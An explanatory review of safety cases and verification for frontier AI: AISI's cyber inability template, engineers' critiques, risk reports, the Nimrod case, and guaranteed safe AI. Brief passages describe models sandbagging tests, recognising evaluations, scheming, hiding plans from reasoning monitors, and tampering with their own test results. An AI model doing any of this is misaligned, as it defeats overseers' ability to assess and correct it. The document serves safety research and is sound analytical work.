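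Buhl and colleagues compared safety cases with specific rules as options for regulators. Rules are easier to check but go out of date. A safety case lets the developer choose its methods, but someone has to judge each case, and a bad one may get through. They thought safety cases probably suited frontier AI, because experts had little confidence in any precise set of rules and there were only a few developers to review.

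Clymer and colleagues gave a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the period of use as an example of an acceptable risk. In Buhl and colleagues' example, the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people had to be below 10⁻⁷ a year, which is 10,000 times stricter for a model in use for one year. Both figures were only illustrations, but the gap shows how little agreement there was about what "safe enough" should mean.

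### From a low test score to a low risk

The institute's first detailed product was *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a template for an inability argument. Three of the seven authors worked at GovAI and four at AISI. They focused on cyberattacks because that risk was fairly well understood, and on inability because developers were already relying on inability arguments, usually without spelling them out. They set no numerical limit on risk because nobody could yet evaluate one reliably.

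The template uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A broad claim at the top rests on narrower claims, and evidence supports the narrowest ones. Any assumption that connects two levels appears as a separate "side-claim". If Boeing had written its reasoning about MCAS this way, the assumption that pilots would react promptly would have appeared as a side-claim that needed evidence. The diagram also includes objections that could defeat a claim, called defeaters.

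A developer who uses the template works down through six steps:

1. *Divide the main claim.* The claim is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer can test for familiar kinds of attack. For new kinds, it has to monitor the model's use after release and be ready to withdraw it.
2. *Choose risk models.* Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. The developer tests at least the easiest ones, on the assumption that a model too weak for those is too weak for the rest.
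3. *Choose substitute tasks.* The developer cannot test a real attack, so it uses security exercises in which the model must find a hidden piece of text. A computer can mark these automatically.
4. *Set a pass mark.* People with different levels of skill try the same exercises without the model. The model must not raise a technically competent non-expert to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity.
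5. *Run the tests.* The model may work alone, with some help from the testers, or as an assistant to volunteers. Independent reviewers can check the results.
6. *Show that the model did its best.* Testers may have given it poor instructions or too few tools. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

Each step in the inference from a low score to a low risk depends on an assumption. The second step is more doubtful for AI than for people, because a language model may fail at something a novice finds easy and succeed at something much harder. The sixth is difficult because success at a task shows that a model has the skill, but failure may only mean that the testers did not bring the skill out. The usual remedy is to train the model on correct solutions to similar exercises and test it again. Goemans and colleagues admit that this can also fail, for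 example if the solutions do not suit the model or an attacker has better training material.

Some of their defeaters concern the company. Its testers may have a commercial reason to pick exercises the model does badly on, and its managers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. An aircraft maker's assessors may face similar pressure, but they must also satisfy a regulator.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that future researchers attach probabilities. This would show how small doubts add up. To take an invented example, if a developer is 95% sure of the assumption at each of the six steps, and the assumptions are independent, the probability that all six hold is about 74% (0.95⁶). If one is false, the model may still be harmless, but the safety case no longer shows that it is.

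Engineering clearly influenced the template. Robin Bloomfield had helped develop the types of argument it uses, and its structure draws on safety case templates for autonomous vehicles that he wrote with Khlaaf and others in 2021. He also gave feedback, and seems to be the only safety engineer among the 23 people thanked in the paper. Goemans and colleagues suggested that developers could use STPA or FMEA to show that they had covered every major type of risk, but did not carry out either analysis. They doubted that much beyond the basic method would transfer from other industries.

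An inability argument partly resembles inherently safe design, such as Varshney's airship without hydrogen. The airship's designers choose the gas, but a model is safe in this way only until its developer improves it. AISI accepted in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a summary for general readers, that confidence in such an argument should fall as test scores approach the limit. Scores have since approached it. In spring 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. The developer of such a model would have to base its safety case mainly on safeguards.

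### Lessons from other industries, by invitation

In the month the template came out, AISI and GovAI held a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area for about 100 invited guests. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and the organisers wanted to help them do it. In *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, AISI called for submissions on how companies could adapt good practice from other industries and what they could learn from those industries about internal governance.

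The guest list was narrower than these questions suggest. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, said in its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request that the first priority was company staff responsible for carrying out the Seoul commitments. Researchers in related areas, "such as experts in risk modelling", came second. A safety engineer could qualify in the second group, and Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their paper for this event. But DSIT withheld the guests' names, so outsiders cannot tell how many were engineers.

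### Sketches as a research plan

Buhl later joined AISI, where she continued to work on safety cases. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues on two further papers, explains how a company might use a safety case from day to day. If someone published a way round a model's safeguards, the incident team could check whether the safety case already covered this method or whether the safeguards needed work.

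They also admitted that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. They did not know how to word the main claim, which notation to use, how to quantify their confidence, or how far test results would generalise. Rushby and other safety engineers had worked on notation and confidence for years, so those two problems would have suited a joint project.

The institute's Alignment Team used safety cases differently, as a way to organise research. In an April 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau described dividing a broad claim about safety into smaller problems that different people could work on at the same time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from May 2025, applied this approach to Irving's earlier idea of debate. The team's research agenda, which AISI published the same year, was to sketch a safety case for each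 promising alignment method, find the gaps, and turn them into well-defined questions for specialists in fields such as theoretical computer science.

The Alignment Team was therefore using safety cases to decide what to study, not whether to build or use a system. This is sensible, because a claim that nobody can support shows where research is missing. But it also makes a safety case much less demanding than in other industries, because there is no finished system to examine and nobody has to approve or reject it. AISI also published a sketch of a control argument, but does not appear to have published a complete safety case for any real model.

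### Looking for safety engineers on the staff

In its early days AISI measured its staff by their experience with AI. In February 2024 Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that it had 23 technical researchers, and that its main staffing measure, the team's combined years of frontier AI experience, had risen from 150 to 168 in about two months. The leaders named in official pages and news reports between 2024 and 2026 had these backgrounds:

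| Person | Role at AISI | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investment |
| Oliver Ilott | First director | Civil service |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | OpenAI, DeepMind |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Neuroscience, work with DeepMind |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Academic machine learning |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, then vice-chair | AI governance at OpenAI |
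| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | GCHQ, an intelligence agency |
| Henry de Zoete | Director | Government advice, a technology company |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer | Civil service |

Four of the nine came from AI companies or AI-related research, three from government, one from intelligence and one from investment. None came from safety-critical engineering. According to AISI's *About*, the advisory board consists of national security and machine learning leaders, and the more than 100 technical staff come from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs". AISI does not name most of these people, so there may be safety engineers among them, but none can be identified.

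In September 2024 AISI advertised for a machine learning research scientist to join its safety-case team, at a salary of £65,000 to £145,000. The first quality listed was research experience in machine learning, AI or computer security. "Safety cases or safety systems knowledge" was one of eight areas for selection, alongside knowledge of how developers design and train frontier models. An experienced railway safety-case engineer would have met that criterion but probably failed several others.

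AISI does hire specialists from other fields when it sees a need. A 2026 advertisement for its chemical and biological team listed virologists, bacteriologists and biosecurity experts among the existing members. For safety cases, however, the institute apparently thought machine learning researchers could learn the subject themselves.

The most senior person in or around AISI with a background in safety-critical systems was Chris Johnson, who became DSIT's first Chief Scientific Adviser in July 2024. Johnson had headed computing science at Glasgow University, and his official biography, *Professor Chris Johnson*, describes research on cyber security in safety-critical systems that operators cannot simply switch off to look for malicious software. He held fellowships in safety-critical systems engineering with NASA and the US Air Force and was an expert witness at the inquiry into the Grenfell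 Tower fire, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Chief Scientific Adviser, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, UK government*. He was well placed to advise the programme, but his post was in the department, not at AISI, and no public document shows that he did advise it.

It is hard to say whether Britain is unusual, because none of the similar bodies in ten other countries seems to have published a breakdown of its staff by profession. The closest counterpart is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American national standards agency. In 2025 the two institutes agreed to exchange staff and to work on measurement and standards for AI models, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The agreement doesn't show that either institute employs safety engineers, although measurement and standards are familiar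 work for engineers.

### A new name and a departing team

The institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on 14 February 2025. Later that year Beaumont arrived from GCHQ, which Transformer took to confirm a focus on national security. The safety-case work continued after the renaming, and the debate sketch came out three months after it.

The larger disruption came in 2026, when Irving, who had led AISI's safety-case work, left along with other members of the Alignment Team who had been using sketches to plan research. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that they had joined researchers from Timaeus, an alignment organisation, to found a non-profit called Sequent because they believed alignment was "not on track". It has since been renamed Resolution and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

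AISI's top management also changed. In August, Beaumont went back to GCHQ and de Zoete became director, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reports. Burnikell, who had commented on the inability template in 2024, became chief strategy officer. The government also abolished DSIT, though Johnson stayed on as adviser to the department that replaced it. In November, AISI's *Careers* page listed no open technical posts.

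It is unclear whether anyone at AISI still writes safety cases. The 2024 advertisement called them an "ambitious new pillar" of the institute's work, but its later "About" page does not include them among seven examples of research areas. Part of the work may continue in a team that AISI began recruiting in early 2026, with Benjamin Hilton, a co-author of the template, as hiring manager. AISI's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* said that models of how people could lose control of AI agents were much less developed than those for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The new team would work out how people could lose control, tell the testers what to look for, and check which dangers remained once safeguards were in place.

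This time, AISI treated experience of writing safety cases in any field as an advantage. It also wanted deep familiarity with either cybersecurity or AI alignment, and planned to draw on the national security community for expertise. The team's task is close to hazard analysis, the third of Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps, whereas AISI had started with the eighth.

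## Safety engineers' assessment of frontier AI safety cases

As AISI and its partners sketched safety cases for frontier models, some of the engineers who had developed the method found serious faults in them. The most detailed criticism comes from Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, where researchers have worked on safety cases since the 1990s. They listed 13 documents by AISI, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, AI developers and others. All the articles among them drew on the engineering literature in some way, but none had been formally peer reviewed.

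Buhl and colleagues had recommended safety cases partly because the nuclear, aviation and autonomous vehicle industries use them, though they admitted that it was unclear what one would look like for frontier AI. Feakins and his co-authors reply that these industries' experience is a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI only if developers adopt the methods as well as the term. Sujan and colleagues' review had already shown that this experience was weak evidence.

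### An argument that begins at release

The York group mainly objects that alignment researchers start their safety argument with a finished model. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, concentrate on the decision to deploy. Engineers start a safety case when they start the design, and they update it until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. A manufacturer tests what happens when a bird strikes a propeller, but the test is one step in an argument that rests mainly on earlier design decisions. A developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has only the last part of such an argument.

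Some decisions made before release matter a good deal, such as whether to remove material about chemical and biological weapons from the training data, or whether to reject a design that performs better but hides the model's reasoning. A safety case that starts at release can record these decisions but comes too late to influence them. It also misses any harm the model does inside the company before release, for example as a coding agent.

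The charge is fair as a complaint about emphasis, but Clymer and colleagues did say that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training, and a later AISI paper briefly discusses development. The York group object that the AISI paper treats arguments about a company's organisation and culture as relevant only to weak systems. They think a careful organisation matters more as models become more capable and harder to understand.

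The comparison with engines is limited, because an engine designer can usually predict what a thicker blade will do, whereas nobody can reliably predict how a change in training will affect a model's goals. Starting earlier would give AI developers more chances to remove hazards, but they would still lack the knowledge that makes an engine designer's decisions good evidence.

### Evidence with no argument above it

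Another criticism concerns AISI's inability template, which includes the claim that the AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues point out that the template offers evidence for this claim but no argument connecting the two. This is a real gap, because for new kinds of attack the template relies on monitoring, which can show only that nobody has noticed one so far. Someone still has to argue that the developer would notice the first such attack in time to stop it.

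Some of their other complaints are weaker. They object to an Apollo Research proposal for a "national security safety case" because engineers have traditionally kept safety and security apart. But Bloomfield and Rushby recommend analysing the two together, so engineers disagree on this too.

The York group also question Clymer and colleagues' threshold for catastrophe, which is thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a badly specified goal is a hazard only if it could do that much harm, and who would decide. Engineers normally record a hazard whatever its severity, then use the severity to decide how much work it deserves. A model that flatters its users might harm many people psychologically without reaching the threshold.

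### York's argument for a frontier model

Feakins and colleagues also drew up their own basic argument in Goal Structuring Notation, whose diagrams are much like the one in AISI's template but with goals in place of claims. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

The safety case's top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact in the setting where people use it. The case splits this goal by hazardous event, such as deceptive alignment or output that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and then splits each event by stage of the model's life. It uses X for a number that the developer would have to supply.

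| Stage | Evidence on deceptive alignment | Evidence on weapons-related output |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Training made the model's stated reasoning X% more faithful; tests of its internals found signs that it knew about the evaluation in under X% of examples | Filtering the training data cut harmful output by X% compared with earlier models; training on human feedback cut it by X% |
| Deployment | Training the model to reason about safety rules cut the risk by X% | Testers needed over X hours to get round the safeguards; only identified organisations can retrain the model |
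| After deployment | Monitoring of some prompts detects unfaithful reasoning with X% accuracy | Monitoring detects harmful output at a rate of X% |

This evidence would not establish the top goal, even with impressive numbers. Most of the figures are relative reductions, which mean little without the starting rate and the acceptable one. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced scheming to under 1% of test cases, but if the remaining rate were 0.5%, a model that handled a million similar tasks would scheme in 5,000 of them. The figure also comes from tests, which a deceptive model might recognise.

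The layers may not be independent either. Suppose each of the three layers stops 90% of deceptive acts. If they fail independently, one act in 1,000 gets past all three. But the controls in the first and third rows both rely partly on the model's stated reasoning, and a model that kept its plans out of that reasoning could defeat both. If those two always missed the same acts, one in 100 would get through.

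The diagram itself also has gaps. The deployment claim about deception concerns oversight by a second model, but its evidence seems to come from a training method. The goals at the bottom rest directly on results, with no explanation of why a given percentage is enough. The notation permits this, but the York group found much the same fault in AISI's template. The list of hazardous events ends in "etc", although the top goal covers every route to catastrophe.

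Feakins and his co-authors present the diagram as an illustration to build on, and they note that the developer must justify its confidence that the hazard list is complete. The diagram improves on the alignment sketches by giving decisions about training data a definite place, but it also shows that knowing the engineers' method well is not enough to fill the gaps in the evidence.

### Safe AI or the safe use of AI

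Bloomfield and Rushby examined company and government safety frameworks rather than individual safety cases, and found that none of them mentioned guards or defence in depth. Developers tested a model by trying to provoke bad behaviour, then adjusted the same model to correct it. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to a fox guarding the henhouse.

They also thought that developers defined the system too narrowly, as the algorithm alone. They would include the infrastructure that delivers it and the people who use it, most of whom, unlike pilots, have no training. They mentioned the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, when a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world. A bad update to a popular model could likewise affect all its customers at once, whatever the model's goals.

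No one had worked out how much risk from AI is tolerable. Engineers treat this as partly a political question, because it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, people have judged a death caused by an autonomous vehicle to be 100 times less tolerable than one caused by a human driver. Setting a limit for AI also requires comparing slight distress among very many chatbot users with a single accident at an AI-controlled chemical plant. Until someone sets that limit, a safety case has no standard to meet, and York's diagram has the same problem.

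Safety engineers also complain that AI tests lack a theory connecting what testers measure with what they want to know. In ordinary software, engineers understand why a test that exercises every decision can show that the program contains no unreachable code. When testers try and fail to make a model misbehave, they have no comparable theory for inferring how it will behave in use.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argued that attention had wrongly shifted from the safe use of AI to "safe AI". In a self-driving car, conventional software can check some of what the AI does. A product that is little more than a wrapper around a language model has almost no other components that could check the model, so its makers try to make the model itself trustworthy. They call the alignment of opaque models intractable, and want regulators to require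 external monitors, fail-safe mechanisms and an assurance case for each deployed system.

Their remedy depends on some of the work they reject. They want a language model's output to be checked by something demonstrably more reliable than the model, and they accept that this will often require more AI. But if the checker is also opaque, somebody has to establish that it is trustworthy. They also warned in 2024 that designers cannot simply assume that two different components fail independently.

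They also overlook how much alignment research is already about safe use. Shlegeris and others who work on AI control assume that the model may be hostile and design safeguards for that case. Bloomfield and Rushby think superintelligence is remote and consider existential risk a distraction from the harm that slightly better versions of today's systems could do. That is a forecast about AI rather than a finding of safety engineering, and progress since October 2025 has made it harder to defend, but the case for external checks does not depend on it.

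### Greenblatt's objection and the Nimrod

Clymer, Goemans and their co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to the York group. But Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher at Redwood Research, had already criticised safety cases for a different reason. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he worried that writing a safety case would damage researchers' judgement, because they would be looking for reasons to call a model safe. He added that the company probably would not stop if the argument failed, so there would also be pressure to make the argument look good.

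Greenblatt would rather have companies publish a risk report. It would give the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and the views of employees, and identify risks the company cannot rule out. Experts with no financial ties to the company would review the report and check that the company had not removed important evidence from the public version.

Engineers call what Greenblatt fears "paper safety". Their best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006. Fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who led the inquiry, describes the accident.

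The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which the ministry had paid the manufacturer several hundred thousand pounds to write. Very few people at the aircraft's home base knew that it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks were still open or inadequately controlled, including the fatal one, and the document did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay where the fire started. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* gives the inquiry's verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish".

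Haddon-Cave listed a dozen common failings of military safety cases. One was that they argued an aircraft was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe, and so became self-fulfilling. This is very close to Greenblatt's objection. The problem also occurred outside the military. The inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice.

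Feakins and colleagues noticed the similarity and answered that building a proper safety case means collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Their answer describes good practice, but Greenblatt was predicting what companies would do under commercial pressure. The Nimrod safety case supports his prediction, since an experienced manufacturer and an independent adviser still produced a document that missed the main dangers.

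A good counterargument, which Greenblatt discusses, is that requiring critics to produce evidence of danger lets a company protect itself by not looking for any. If the developer instead has to prove that its model is safe and can't, the natural conclusion is that it should stop. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but doubts that a poor safety case would make anyone act. He would let a company include a safety case in its risk report, together with criticism of it.

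A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that the situation would be different if somebody evaluated the safety cases and had the power to stop unsafe research, which AISI does not have. Clymer has also come to prefer risk reports for now, but still expects safety cases to help researchers think clearly, for example about failures too rare to show up in tests.

Risk reports can have some of the same faults. Anthropic's first was 104 pages long, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on it, suggests adding a section on risks the company did not consider. The Nimrod's safety case was also long, but its omissions mattered more than its length.

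### Two meanings of "risk case"

Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable but wanted to reform them. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", to remind people to manage risk rather than assume safety. He said they should be short, and that the armed services or their regulator should write them with help from the crews, instead of leaving the job to industry. Greenblatt's preference for independent authors is consistent with taking the job away from the manufacturer. But outsiders who did not know how people used a model could repeat the other mistake in the Nimrod safety case, leaving out the people with practical experience.

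This history also bears on York's criticism of the advice to read a risk case alongside the safety case, which Clymer and colleagues gave and the International AI Safety Report repeated. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence had reviewed and rejected risk cases, which were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

According to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, the defence secretary promised in 2009 that a new military aviation regulator would set requirements for risk cases. By 2012 the regulations used the term "safety case" again, and the panel counted the recommendation as completed. The ministry seems to have dropped the term "risk case" but kept at least part of the reform.

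Clymer and colleagues also used the term differently, for a second document that argues the opposite of the safety case rather than as a new name for the safety case itself. The ministry's reluctance to rename its safety cases is therefore no reason to reject a second document, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend something very similar, which they call a counter-case. The York group are right that the borrowed term causes confusion, but they have not shown that writing an opposing document is bad practice.

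### What the engineers took from alignment

Safety engineers have taken some ideas from alignment researchers in return. The clearest example is York's diagram, in which deceptive alignment is a hazardous event and the evidence includes debate, training against scheming and tests of whether a model can detect that it is being evaluated. An aircraft's safety case needs none of these. But the York group fitted them into an existing notation and did not develop a new way to assess a system that may be trying to deceive its assessors.

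York's "BIG argument" (balanced, integrated and grounded), which Habli, McDermid and five co-authors published in 2025, has a broader scope. It extends York's work on autonomous machines to general-purpose models, and it treats dangerous behaviour that may emerge from advanced capabilities as one part of a wider safety case. The critique's three authors all belong to York's publicly funded doctoral centre for safe AI systems, including Morgan, who is at the law school.

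Bloomfield and Rushby recommend their own stricter form of safety case, Assurance 2.0, for AI. Each claim must follow logically from the claims below it, and whoever writes the case must record possible objections and either refute them or accept them as remaining risks. Reviewers also ask how much a piece of evidence should change their confidence in a claim, and whether it fits the opposite claim equally well.

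This last question suits deceptive models. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. An honest model would pass a certain test 99% of the time, and a deceptive one, which usually recognises the test, would pass 95% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model is deceptive is:

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.096

The assessor's estimate has fallen only from 10% to 9.6%, so the test was hardly worth running for this purpose. Engineers can therefore use their method to express the alignment researchers' worry exactly, although the assessor still needs a basis for the 95% figure. Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed the method by 2021 for critical systems in general, and did not take it from alignment research.

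More recent work treats "safe AI" as part of the safe use of AI. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used a provisional method devised by Bloomfield. They found that developers do not provide a safety case for the general-purpose model, although their customers would benefit from one and could use it in arguing that their own products were safe. They also warn that attacks on the assurance infrastructure could be a source of risk. A model that tampered with its own test results would be one example.

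Safety engineers evidently make little use of ideas from alignment, though no one seems to have counted how often they do. The clearest examples here are three publications and a doctoral centre, most of which involve either York or Bloomfield. York lists 13 documents that borrow in the other direction, though neither list is complete. Feakins and colleagues published their critique in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI, where AI researchers were more likely to see it than the engineers who certify aircraft. There is no sign yet that any of this work has changed an engineering standard.

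## Guaranteed safe AI and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

York's engineers and Bloomfield tried to fit AI into a safety case. In May 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues were more ambitious, arguing in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of highly capable AI should have to give a quantitative guarantee of its safety. They pointed out that society already holds aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices to very strict standards. They did not think tests could provide such a guarantee. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

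### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The guarantee comes from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, using the terms of that model. The verifier checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification without anyone needing to understand how the AI works internally. It produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure, that other people can check.

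Each component can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary tests and automated attacks at levels 1 to 5. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the developer knows how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. At level 10 there is a proof short enough for a person to read.

### A thermostat with a proof

Suppose a neural network controls the heater in a care-home bedroom, turning it on or off every ten minutes. The numbers here are invented.

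- *World model.* In ten minutes the room warms by 0.2 to 0.6°C if the heater is on, and cools by 0.1 to 0.5°C if it is off. The model gives ranges because it does not predict the weather.
- *Safety specification.* The room stays between 17 and 23°C.
- *Verifier.* It proves that the network always turns the heater on below 17.5°C and off above 22.4°C.

This guarantees the specification if the room starts within the range. Over the next ten minutes, a room below 17.5°C can only warm up, to less than 18.1°C, and a room above 22.4°C can only cool, to no less than 21.9°C. Between those thresholds, the network can at worst let the room cool from 17.5 to 17.0°C or heat it from 22.4 to 23.0°C. The room is therefore still within the range after ten minutes, and the same reasoning applies to every ten minutes after that. Nobody needs to understand what the network has learned to do between the thresholds,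 because the guarantee holds whatever it does there.

The guarantee covers every situation the world model allows, including those nobody has tested. It does not cover a window left open in January, because in the model the room never cools by more than 0.5°C. It also does not cover carbon monoxide from a faulty heater, because the specification includes only temperature. The guarantee depends on an accurate thermometer, as MCAS depended on its angle-of-attack sensor.

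Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, the specification holds for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is 1 in 100,000. A day has 144 steps and a year has 52,560:

(1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.9986

(1 − 10⁻⁵)⁵²⁵⁶⁰ ≈ 0.59

ε has to be estimated from observation, because the proof does not establish its value. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that ε is this small would take 300,000 steps without an exception, or 5.7 years of readings from one room. The method therefore moves the statistical problem from the controller to the model of the room. This is still useful, because the owner could replace the network and reuse the same readings.

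Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong and, if it finds them, hands control to a simpler backup. Engineers would recognise this as a guard. If the bedroom cooled by 2°C in ten minutes, the monitor could turn on the heater and call a nurse.

### The 17 authors

The authors came from several fields, and some could appear in more than one row of this table:

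| Main background | Authors |
|---|---|
| Alignment and catastrophic risk | David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro, Ben Goldhaber, Nora Ammann |
| Formal methods and logic | Sanjit Seshia, Joseph Halpern, Clark Barrett, Jeannette Wing |
| Control engineering and robotics | Alessandro Abate, Ding Zhao |
| Machine learning and cognitive science | Yoshua Bengio, Christian Szegedy, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Joshua Tenenbaum |

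Four members of the group, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple, had noticed at the UK's AI summit at Bletchley Park how similar their plans were. In 2014, MIRI had treated verification as a useful complement to agent theory, but this group made it central to its approach.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" has 17 authors, none of them known mainly for hazard analysis or safety cases. Its acknowledgements include Heidy Khlaaf, who led the hazard analysis of Codex, and it covers safety engineering in one short paragraph in a list of related fields. The proposal connects alignment to formal methods and control much more than to system safety.

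### Three steps out of eight

Bloomfield and Rushby criticised AI safety frameworks for ignoring guards and defence in depth, but made an exception for this proposal. Still, they found only three of their eight engineering steps in it. The world model corresponds to the description of the environment, the specification to the safety requirements, and the verifier to verification. They accepted that the other steps might be implicit, but wanted explicit attention to hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case, which they considered the most important steps and the most prone to failure.

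In the care home, the verifier can't help with hazard analysis, requirements validation or the assurance case. Hazard analysis would cover other ways the heater could harm the person in the bed, and might identify carbon monoxide. Requirements validation would check whether 17°C is warm enough for a frail resident. The assurance case would have to justify the figure of 0.5°C.

If Bloomfield and Rushby are right about aviation, the proposal adds rigour to verification, the one step that has not caused crashes. Learned systems are much harder to verify than an aircraft's hand-written code, so the comparison is a little unfair. AI probably needs stronger verification, but it also needs the other steps.

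The proposal includes some requirements validation. Dalrymple and colleagues want public deliberation to set the acceptable risk, and suggest that AI could criticise draft specifications or find cases where two drafts conflict. But the proposal lacks a systematic search for hazards. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* nevertheless describes the approach as "safety engineering applied to ASL-4 AI", using Anthropic's label for systems at roughly human level or above. Ammann means that the approach works by containing a powerful AI instead of trying to change its goals.

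The proponents also consider the risk that the AI might hide something harmful in an answer that passes the check, a worry few engineers have about their components. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, so it conveys at most one bit of information. Most practical tasks have many acceptable answers, and for those Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the AI's choice could carry.

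### Open windows, viruses and human minds

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He argued that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much about AI in the real world.

Ammann replied that a model can be correct without being exact. The thermostat's model only gives limits on how fast the temperature can change and doesn't predict the temperature itself. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything that could happen and perhaps some things that could not.

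It is hard to make such a model narrow enough to be useful. Suppose the care home's engineers allowed for an open window by assuming that the room might cool by 3°C in ten minutes even with the heater on. Under that assumption, the temperature could leave the permitted range within half an hour whatever the controller did, so the verifier could not guarantee that it would stay in range. The engineers would do better to lock the window, which would restrict the environment much as an operational design domain does for a car.

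A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* said that useful models of this kind were not feasible, and that a runtime monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second objection is mistaken, because the monitor checks the world model, which the proof assumes is accurate.

The first complaint is stronger in biology. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, Ammann would model how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

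People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing a set of possible human behaviours and verifying the AI against all of them. This could work for a pedestrian, whose speed is limited. But Ammann also wanted to cover AI that can exploit human psychology, and another commenter asked how anyone could define a set guaranteed to include every way people might respond to such an AI. Ammann concedes in the post that the approach is unpromising for chatbots and suits well-understood systems without chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

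Dalrymple and colleagues reply more boldly that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate picture of the world, so if AI becomes that dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. However, that picture might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can read, and the proposal calls for a model that people can audit. Dickson's objection therefore seems decisive for a general-purpose assistant, at least for now, but not for a grid.

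### ARIA's £59 million programme

Dalrymple was already testing the idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a "gatekeeper", an AI that would check another AI's behaviour against agreed limits. The programme has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to late 2027.

| Part | Plan in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
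|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language and software for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs | Expanded and redesigned for large numbers of AI agents |
| Machine learning | One British institution adapts frontier models to write world models, find proofs and train controllers | Cancelled, with £18 million moved to tools |
| Applications | Two to four teams use gatekeepers in real industries | Cybersecurity first, with £22 million for eight projects |

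The intended demonstrations included balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and improving clinical trials. One sample specification limited the probability that an AI controller would injure someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. Dalrymple also had a political aim, to get rival developers to agree to use gatekeepers. They might have good reason to agree if gatekeepers could make advanced AI safe within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Those figures came from a simplified game-theoretic model.

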